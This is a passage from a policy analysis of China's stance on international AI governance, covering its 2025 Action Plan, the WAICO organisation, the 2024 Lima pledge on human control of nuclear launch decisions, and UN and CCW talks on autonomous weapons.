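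| Risk | "Unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Right to develop | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | Help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" |
| Technology barriers | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| United Nations | Discussions on "an international institution to govern AI" | The UN as "the main channel", with support for a scientific panel and a dialogue |
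| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude" | Nothing |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None |

The softer language on barriers may have been meant to attract more countries, including those that oppose barriers but would not join an attack on American sanctions. The loss of the phrase "human control" probably matters less than it seems. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Xi called for keeping AI under human control when he opened the same conference a year later.

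Most of the Action Plan is about building more AI and using it more widely. China urged governments to "speed up" the construction of data centres and computing power, encouraged "bold experimentation and exploration", and wanted public services to lead in adopting the technology. Neither of the two passages that might look like restraint sets a limit on how powerful a developer can make its models. One warns against "redundant investment and resource waste", which is advice on spending money well. The other proposes energy and water efficiency standards for AI, which could raise the cost of a very large data centre.

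Only the tenth of the thirteen points is mainly about safety, and it is more practical than the corresponding part of the Initiative. China proposed timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing models, and information sharing about threats. It also wanted countries to develop ways of responding to AI emergencies. In the twelfth point, on help for developing countries, it suggested "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would accept the results of another's tests.

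Mutual recognition of test results could be useful for verification. Before two governments can accept each other's results, they have to agree on what to test and how, and they would need the same agreement to ban a capability. Mutual recognition would not be enough by itself, because it normally means trusting the other side's laboratory, whereas a rival checking on a slowdown would want to see the evidence for itself, including for unreleased models. The Action Plan also has no threshold beyond which a bad result would stop development or deployment, and no list of dangerous capabilities like the one in the Seoul ministerial statement.

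China backed the "establishment and early operation" of two UN mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it did not ask for a body with power over developers. A panel can establish what the risks are and a dialogue can bring governments together to discuss them, which are the first two of the five steps. China's support for the panel still has some value, because a slowdown would be easier to negotiate if both countries accepted the same account of the danger. A draft of the founding terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), confines both bodies to non-military AI, so neither could deal with a military project using the same frontier models. States debate nuclear command and autonomous weapons elsewhere at the UN.

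### The World AI Cooperation Organization

According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, at the conference where China released the plan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of the other founding members signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The 29 founders included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

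Only the word "orderly" in that description could suggest a limit on development, and it is too vague to count as one. The ministry's account doesn't mention human control, dangerous capabilities or inspections. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of mostly post-Soviet telecoms authorities, lists similar aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): more international cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian account of the agreement, adds joint research and education, help coordinating national strategies, and the spread of AI through industry and medicine.

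Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as announced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He spoke of the organisation as still being set up and said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

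In late November 2026, WAICO had a treaty and a host country but had barely begun work. It is unclear whether the treaty was in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the date it would take effect and the date of the Russian government decree accepting it, and may have confused the two. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that members had already held a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian diplomat demanded affordable access to computing power and AI models for every country and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China had used in 2023. Another Iranian official proposed a department for AI ethics, and said that ethics, technological progress and deployment should not hold one another back.

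WAICO also complicates China's position on the UN. In 2023 Beijing wanted governments to discuss a governing institution within the UN framework, and in 2025 it called the UN the main channel. The body it then created is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese officials can argue that the two are compatible. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Klerk.ru reports that WAICO treats the UN as its central platform. Still, China has more influence over an organisation that it proposed, hosts and was first to ratify than it would have over a UN agency.

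Xi's speech at the 2026 conference combined the same themes as the written proposals. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and said China would balance development and security so that AI remained "safe, reliable and controllable". According to InfoCom, he also called for greater awareness of risk and objected to any country placing its own security above that of others. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) highlights the plan's measures to provide more high-quality data, better access to computing power and more open-source development. The commission,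 whose consent a slowdown would probably need, was therefore promising other countries more of the resources that advance AI.

### Would Beijing accept limits through the UN?

One interpretation of these proposals is that China would accept limits on AI only from a system centred on the UN. A plausible reason is that a small group of rich democracies could write rules that preserved their own lead, and China had watched the United States and its allies build a network of safety institutes without it. In a universal body, China would have a say from the start, along with many developing countries that share its complaints about access. Guterres made the general case in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

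The best textual support for this interpretation comes near the end of the Initiative, where China asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". Countries could have an equal right to develop AI and still accept a limit that applies to all of them. But much would depend on what counts as equal. Suppose, using invented figures, that American capability stands at 100 on some scale and China's at 80, and that each gains 20 points a year. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree instead on a common ceiling of 110, the United States reaches it after six months and China after eighteen, and the gap disappears. China could therefore probably defend a ceiling as an equal rule much more easily than a proportional slowdown, especially one that left the export controls in place. American negotiators would presumably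 prefer the slowdown.

China evidently doesn't need a UN setting to discuss AI risk, or even to accept a ban on one use, so the word "only" makes the interpretation too strong. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts at summits outside the UN. It reached its understanding on nuclear launch decisions directly with the United States, and in September 2026 it agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI. A reciprocal slowdown would also depend mainly on China and the United States. Waiting for a global consensus would give every other government a chance to delay it, and a government that wanted no limits could insist on the UN for that reason.

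The rival interpretation is that China is seeking technology and influence, and that its proposals do not limit the pace of frontier work. Caixin Global, part of a Chinese business news group, saw WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. If Chinese companies supply the models and Chinese institutions train the officials, other countries may adopt Chinese standards because they are convenient. The article also interprets Xi's warning against "overstretching the national security concept" as a rebuke to American policy.

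Most of the wording supports this second view. When China wants something from other governments, such as an end to coercive measures or faster construction of data centres, it generally says so plainly. On safety, it mostly asks for frameworks, assessments and exchanges of practice, which place little burden on a leading developer. WAICO's membership also supports this view. According to the Business Times article, none of the 29 original signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union, so the United States is absent. A limit adopted there would bind China but not its main rival, which is not what a conditionally willing government would want.

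The safety passages are harder to explain as a bid for access alone, because China did not need to mention emergency response or mutual recognition of tests to win over countries that wanted chips and training. Some of its officials and advisers probably do want international safety work and have managed to get it into the official texts. In 2023 China raised the possibility of an institution to govern AI, and by 2026 it had founded its own. But it gave that institution the tasks of cooperation, access and training, and the Foreign Ministry has not claimed that the institution has any power to tell a laboratory to stop.

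## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

China's clearest agreement with the United States on limiting AI is that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed this on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. This is the third of the five steps described earlier, a ban on one use. China had not previously accepted anything so specific alongside its main rival, either at the summits or in its own proposals.

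### The path to Lima

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge two years earlier, in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised that humans would control, and take part in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision about using nuclear weapons. The pledge therefore covers the warnings and analysis a leader relies on and the orders that follow, as well as the decision itself.

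Washington wanted Beijing to make a similar promise. Press reports before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 suggested that they might agree to keep AI out of nuclear control, but they agreed only to hold government talks on AI. In May 2024, shortly before those talks, Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western pledge. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May and were the first formal ones on AI between the two countries, according to the Vietnamese state broadcaster's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (VOV World, 2024). The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

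In 2024 China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. But in July Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" at a conference on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint repeated the Western formula on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the two presidents' agreement on human control in Lima two months later came "after months of reported resistance".

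It is unclear why Beijing changed its mind. At the briefing in Lima, which the White House published as *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter raised China's refusal in Seoul and asked whether its position had moved. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he could not speak for the Chinese, and added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The wording may explain the change, since the Lima statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and omits the phrase about informing and executing. China may have been willing all along to promise human control over the decision itself, but unwilling to promise anything about the systems around it. Timing may also have helped, because Donald Trump was to take office in two months and Xi had reason to want a calm handover.

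Sullivan said it was the first time that the United States and China had made this statement. The United States had already made its own pledge in 2022, so the new development was that China had joined it. The American public radio station WUTC (2024) described it as the first time that China had made such a statement. Beijing had not previously made a joint promise with Washington to rule out letting a machine launch its missiles, but this does not imply that it had considered doing so.

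### What each government published

The two presidents signed no joint document, so the agreement exists only in each government's account of it. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Beijing published two accounts on the morning of 17 November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and about three and a half hours later a spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

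| Subject | White House | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "Address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "Deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control" over the decision | Leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision |
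| Other military AI | Consider the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Consider the risks and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Deadline or means of checking | None | None | None |

The three versions match almost word for word on nuclear weapons. The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" may only reflect translation, and the spokesperson used the same verb as the Americans. Such close agreement is unusual in the record so far; the two sides' accounts of the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting differed much more.

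The other rows are less consistent. Beijing's main readout kept the promise to cooperate on "AI for good for all" but left out the risks of AI and the passage on military AI. The spokesperson then included both in a list of "common understandings" from the meeting. China therefore accepted the fuller text, but anyone who read only the main readout would have missed two of the three points about danger. The passage on military AI was easy for Beijing to accept because the White House had in effect adopted wording from China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

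The sentence on nuclear weapons is also weaker than some of the headlines. Both governments recorded that the leaders affirmed or stressed a need, and neither wrote that its country "will" or "must never" do anything. To "maintain" human control also implies that humans already have it, so neither country would need to change what it does. The sentence appears among the passages on AI but does not mention AI. News agencies added that contrast. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports that the leaders called for human control "instead of AI", and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) uses similar terms. The two presidents surely meant this, but a diplomat looking for room to manoeuvre would start from the official text.

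### Where AI can enter nuclear operations

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a sequence of events, and software could take over some of the work at every stage.

1. Early warning. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground track whatever is coming. AI could sort these signals faster than people can and judge whether they show an attack.
2. Analysis. Staff combine the warning with other intelligence, such as the movements of enemy submarines and mobile launchers. AI could search far more images and messages than human analysts, and estimate what the enemy intends.
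3. Decision advice. Officers present the leader with options and their likely results. AI could draw up the options, simulate the outcomes and recommend one.
4. The launch decision. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
5. Delivery. Commanders pass the order to the forces, crews launch the weapons, and the weapons travel to their targets. AI could route the orders, change targets or steer the weapon. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, would have to travel a long way with nobody on board.

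The Lima statement covers only the fourth stage, so China and the United States could each automate the other four and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

A human who decides based on a machine's warning may still have very little control. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to overrule the system. He judged the warning a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles.

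A calculation with invented figures shows why this is hard. Suppose that a warning system detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Suppose also that the true chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001), or about 0.1%.

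A leader who knows only that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily be nearly sure that an attack is under way, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. If another program then recommended immediate retaliation and gave the leader four minutes to answer, the Lima statement's requirement would still be met, because the leader would make the decision.

Neither government has said publicly that "human control" over a decision requires enough time and reliable information to make it properly. Some would read that requirement into the statement because they think the phrase is meaningless without it. The standard is sensible, but the two presidents could have used the broader Western formula in Lima if they had wanted to cover the earlier stages.

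### The votes at the United Nations

A year later Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to go further. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution of 1 December 2025, member states demanded human control and oversight over the whole nuclear command, control and communications system. They warned that AI could distort what decision-makers see and shorten the time they have to respond. They also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

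The three texts compare as follows, on a plain reading of each.

| Stage | Lima, 2024 | US, British and French pledge, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Not covered | Covered where critical to informing the decision | Covered as part of the command system |
| Analysis | Not covered | Covered where critical to informing the decision | Covered where it feeds the command system |
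| Decision advice | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Launch decision | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Delivery | Not covered | Covered where critical to executing the decision | Orders covered; guidance of the weapon itself unclear |

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its disarmament committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

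The United Nations named nine countries that voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, so it must have voted in favour, abstained or not voted. China's explanation of its position to the committee does not show which, because supporters such as Australia and Egypt and abstainers such as India and Japan also gave explanations.

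An abstention seems the most likely of the three. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had turned their backs on Mexico's attempts to find common ground, which would be odd if China had just voted for the draft. China also had reason to object to being told to publish its nuclear policies. A few days earlier, when it opposed a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, its delegate had rejected uniform standards of nuclear transparency. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), he argued that each country should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions.

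Whichever way China voted, its vote is poor evidence of whether it would let AI launch a nuclear weapon. The United States, Britain and France all opposed the resolution even though they had pledged to keep humans in control, and India abstained while stating that humans would make its nuclear decisions. These governments were mostly judging whether the General Assembly should write rules for their arsenals. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the Arms Control Association, an American research group, linked the U.S. vote to the Trump administration's wish to win the AI race.

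Russia raised the objection most relevant to the Lima statement. Its delegate told the committee that governments had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control, so any promise would be open to varied interpretations. Russia concluded that the resolution was premature and that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject mainly among themselves. It was right about the missing definitions, and the Lima statement has the same problem because neither president defined human control. But this could equally be a reason to negotiate a definition, which the United States and China could do without waiting for anyone else.

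The Assembly gave the Lima statement some standing beyond the two countries by taking note of it in the resolution and urging other governments to make similar statements. Opponents forced separate votes on two other paragraphs, but nobody asked for one on this passage. Australia's delegate counted the statement among the "existing commitments" of the nuclear powers. If either country were found to have automated its launch decision, other governments would have a text to quote against it.

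Members also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. The Western pledge had come out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review process, but the treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the parties adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command.

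### What China gave up

China had no known plan to let AI make nuclear launch decisions when it agreed to keep them under human control. The Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the armed forces, and its leaders would find few decisions harder to hand to a machine. China has also pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that intends only to retaliate, and can do so after an attack, has less need for a system that reacts in seconds.

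Automation might tempt a nuclear power that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave any orders, because a system that retaliated by itself might discourage the attack. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, although accounts generally describe it as leaving the final launch to officers in a bunker. China has fewer warheads than the United States and has long worried about a disabling first strike, so an automated system could in theory have been useful to it. No public evidence suggests that Beijing had pursued one.

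For the same reasons, China's promise was probably not conditional on American restraint. A Chinese leader would want to keep control of China's missiles even if Washington automated its own launch decisions, and perhaps more so, because a crisis with an automated opponent would call for extra care. Because both countries prefer human control whatever the other does, their agreement is weak evidence of how either would behave when restraint meant giving something up.

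The statement does not cover any of the uses of AI that China might want. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, which means firing back before the incoming missiles land. This posture relies heavily on warning and analysis, where speed is valuable and errors are dangerous. If the Pentagon is right, Beijing has a growing reason to use AI in both stages. The Western formula would have restricted that use, because it would have required roughly a promise to keep warning and analysis under human control.

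The statement also sets no deadline and provides for no penalties or inspections, so each country has to take the other's word. Checking software inside a weapons system would be very difficult even with both governments' consent. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

He made a different case for the agreement, arguing that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he told reporters, and human control over nuclear use was a straightforward principle to build on. *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two countries' readouts by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also picked out the sentence on human control as the one notable development in an American text that largely repeated the previous year's.

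The commitment to human control over nuclear launch decisions was the first limit on a use of AI that China and the United States had agreed with each other. Xi made it in person, so it is much harder to disown or forget than a vice-minister's speech. It is also specific enough that a government would clearly violate it by letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch, whereas a promise to make AI "human-centric" is too vague to clearly violate. The commitment seems to have survived a change of US president. Asked in Lima whether Trump would keep it, Sullivan said he had no assurance of any kind, but two years later Trump's treasury secretary described a wider understanding with Xi on military decisions.

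Beijing also accepted the statement without winning any US concession on chips. In Lima, Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's policy of tight controls on a few advanced technologies. Sullivan said that Biden defended the policy, and the controls stayed in place. China can evidently agree to a measure against a shared danger despite its grievance over technology, at least when it gives up little by agreeing.

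A slowdown would test that separation much harder. In Beijing's main readout from Lima, Xi used the phrase "red lines" for four matters on which Washington must not challenge China: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Anyone proposing to hold back Chinese AI would have to persuade him that the proposal did not cross the red line on development.

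## Autonomous weapons and other military AI

The Lima statement covers a single decision made at the top of government. Armed forces also use AI to find and strike ordinary targets, and since 2014 governments have debated at the United Nations about weapons that could do so without a person choosing the target. These are formally called lethal autonomous weapons systems, though campaigners call them killer robots. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties, which include China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

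### A ban on use but not development

In December 2016 China told the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that it supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the convention's protocol on blinding lasers. According to Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, China submitted a second paper in April 2018 that left out the support for a treaty and defined the weapons very narrowly. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any new law at the same meeting.

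Campaigners then asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover. The delegates replied that China supported banning the use of such weapons, but not their development or production, according to *Report on Activities*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of the meeting (Wareham, 2018). This is one of the few known occasions on which someone asked Beijing directly whether a limit on using a military technology should extend to building it.

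A ban on use alone can still do some good. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep making them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them. In the Second World War, the main European powers largely avoided using gas on the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation, though Japan used it in China. Each side still had to prepare for the other to break the rule. An AI slowdown would have to restrain development, which the Protocol did not restrict.

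Kania notes that on the day of the announcement in Geneva, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest was consistent with China's position, which allowed development, but it shows how little that position required of the Chinese military.

### The 2022 criteria

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that governments ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, all taken from the 2018 paper. The table applies these characteristics to a drone that searches an area, selects its own targets and attacks them, though its operator can recall it at any time.

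| Criterion | Meaning in China's paper | The recallable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Met |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not met, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Not met |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Not met if the drone attacks only certain targets, such as armoured vehicles |
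| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Not met unless the drone keeps learning after launch |

China proposed a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacked any one of them would fall outside it. A drone that could be recalled would not be banned, however many people it killed and even if no human helped choose them. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, or by freezing the software before launch so that the weapon could not learn.

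The remaining combination describes a weapon that hardly any armed force would want, because commanders could not stop it and it would kill regardless of the target and change in unexpected ways. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth criterion limits the ban to weapons that nobody could lawfully use. China also suggested following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids using or transferring those weapons but not developing them.

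Under the paper's definitions, the recallable drone would probably count as acceptable. An acceptable weapon can have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. Each country would choose its own measures to ensure this. But recalling a drone depends on a radio link, and enemies jam radio links, which is one reason armed forces want autonomous drones. Once an enemy had jammed the link, nobody could suspend the drone, so it would no longer count as acceptable. It would not count as unacceptable either, because it would still attack only certain targets and would not be learning. China proposed no rule for weapons that fall between its two categories.

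Reaching Critical Will, which monitored the 2022 talks, described the five characteristics as a package, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published at the US Military Academy, also treats them as cumulative. A more generous reading is possible because China described the characteristics as including "but not limited to" these five and encouraged more specific tests of autonomy and evolution. Negotiators could treat a weapon with all five as the clearest case and then add others. Canada also pointed out that the emphasis on lethality could allow countries to make and use non-lethal autonomous weapons.

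The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a much wider ban. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the committee wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target humans directly. This rule would ban the drone in the example if it hunted soldiers, even though its operator could call it back. The drone might not be banned if it attacked only empty vehicles, but the committee wants to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons too.

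China addressed development in one sentence of its paper, writing that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". This is the closest China has come in these talks to asking for slower work on a military technology. However, China proposed no common standard, so each government would decide for itself what self-restraint required. China also did not make its own restraint depend on anyone else's. Earlier in the paper, it warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

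### The summits on military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers every military use of AI, including logistics and intelligence. The Netherlands hosted the first, and each has produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse. The endorsement figures below come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, and, for the latest summit, from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

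| Summit | Text on offer | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | "Call to Action": general appeal for responsible military use of AI, with humans accountable | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action": more specific principles, including human control over nuclear weapons | More than 60 | Declined | Endorsed |
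| A Coruña, February 2026 | "Pathways to Action": practical steps such as clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight | 45 | Declined | Declined |

At The Hague, China's representative urged countries to work through the United Nations and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The Call to Action was general enough for China to endorse. After the Seoul summit, China's Foreign Ministry referred to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and said its delegation had explained China's principles, but it did not identify an objection to the Blueprint. One likely objection is to the passage on nuclear weapons, which was broader than what Xi accepted in Lima two months later.

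It is unclear why China declined again in A Coruña. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, gives no single reason for the low number of signatories, but several delegates told her that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. That may explain European governments' hesitation better than China's refusal. RSIS notes that the A Coruña text was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States supported.

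China refused to endorse the Seoul text even though the United States did, so American participation was evidently not enough to bring China in. None of the three texts provided for verification, which might have been a reason to refuse, but there is no sign that Beijing asked for inspections or offered to endorse a stronger text that included them.

### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No country can veto them, and their wording has gradually come closer to a demand for a treaty.

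In December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved informal consultations in New York by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few countries, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. The following December, the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the Assembly used this resolution to ask the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". The vote totals do not show how China voted in either year.

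On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. China abstained, along with eight others including Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

The Assembly also votes on broader resolutions about military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, introduced one in 2024. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it in committee, so China did not oppose it. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing resolutions on military uses of AI.

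Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Agence France-Presse that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" on autonomous weapons. China says it favours a binding agreement, but only once conditions have matured. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, repeated that condition in May 2026. China has not said publicly what would make conditions mature, so it can support a treaty in principle while objecting to any proposed date for negotiating one.

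Meng also said that China opposed "the development and use" of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. Taken literally, this goes further than the 2018 position, which did not cover development. But he was answering questions at a conference, and Chinese diplomats could say that only a weapon meeting all five criteria of 2022 lacks human control. China's *Working paper* (2025), a formal submission to the CCW six months earlier, was more cautious. It asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, and did not call for a ban or a treaty. It also described the CCW as the most appropriate forum for the subject, which would let China keep the veto it wants.

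### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the one that opened on 16 November 2026 was due to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September, the expert group on autonomous weapons had agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The United States wanted five more years of work, leading to non-binding guidelines.

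Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. The group will again need consensus, so Russia, the United States or China could each block such a protocol.

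China was apparently not among the main opponents of a new protocol. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian's reporting, lists China and Iran among the countries that expressed support for one or willingness to accept it, and says Russia led the opposition. China had abstained in New York only three weeks earlier. The two positions are consistent if Beijing is willing to discuss a protocol in a forum where it has a veto but does not want the General Assembly to set the timetable.

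China could also voice support in Geneva with little risk that treaty negotiations would begin, because Russia was determined to block a mandate for them. After a session in August 2019, Laura Nolan of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told TIME that the Chinese seemed happy to hang back while the Russians obstructed the talks (*Could China Develop Killer Robots in the Near Future?*).

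### Would the ban cost China anything?

Critics say China chose its definition so that the ban would not cover any weapon it wants. Peter Singer, an American specialist on modern warfare, told TIME that China was working on the technology while trying to use international law to limit its competitors. Kania thought Beijing might hope to put pressure on democracies, where the public is more sensitive to the issue. She also found that the Chinese military had a much broader definition. Its 2011 dictionary described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The recallable drone meets that definition but not the one Chinese diplomats use in Geneva.

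Kania did not expect China to use uncontrollable weapons even without a treaty, because she thought its armed forces were reluctant to give much independence to people, let alone machines. If she is right, China's leaders would sincerely object to a weapon that met all five criteria, but banning it would not require them to give up anything they wanted.

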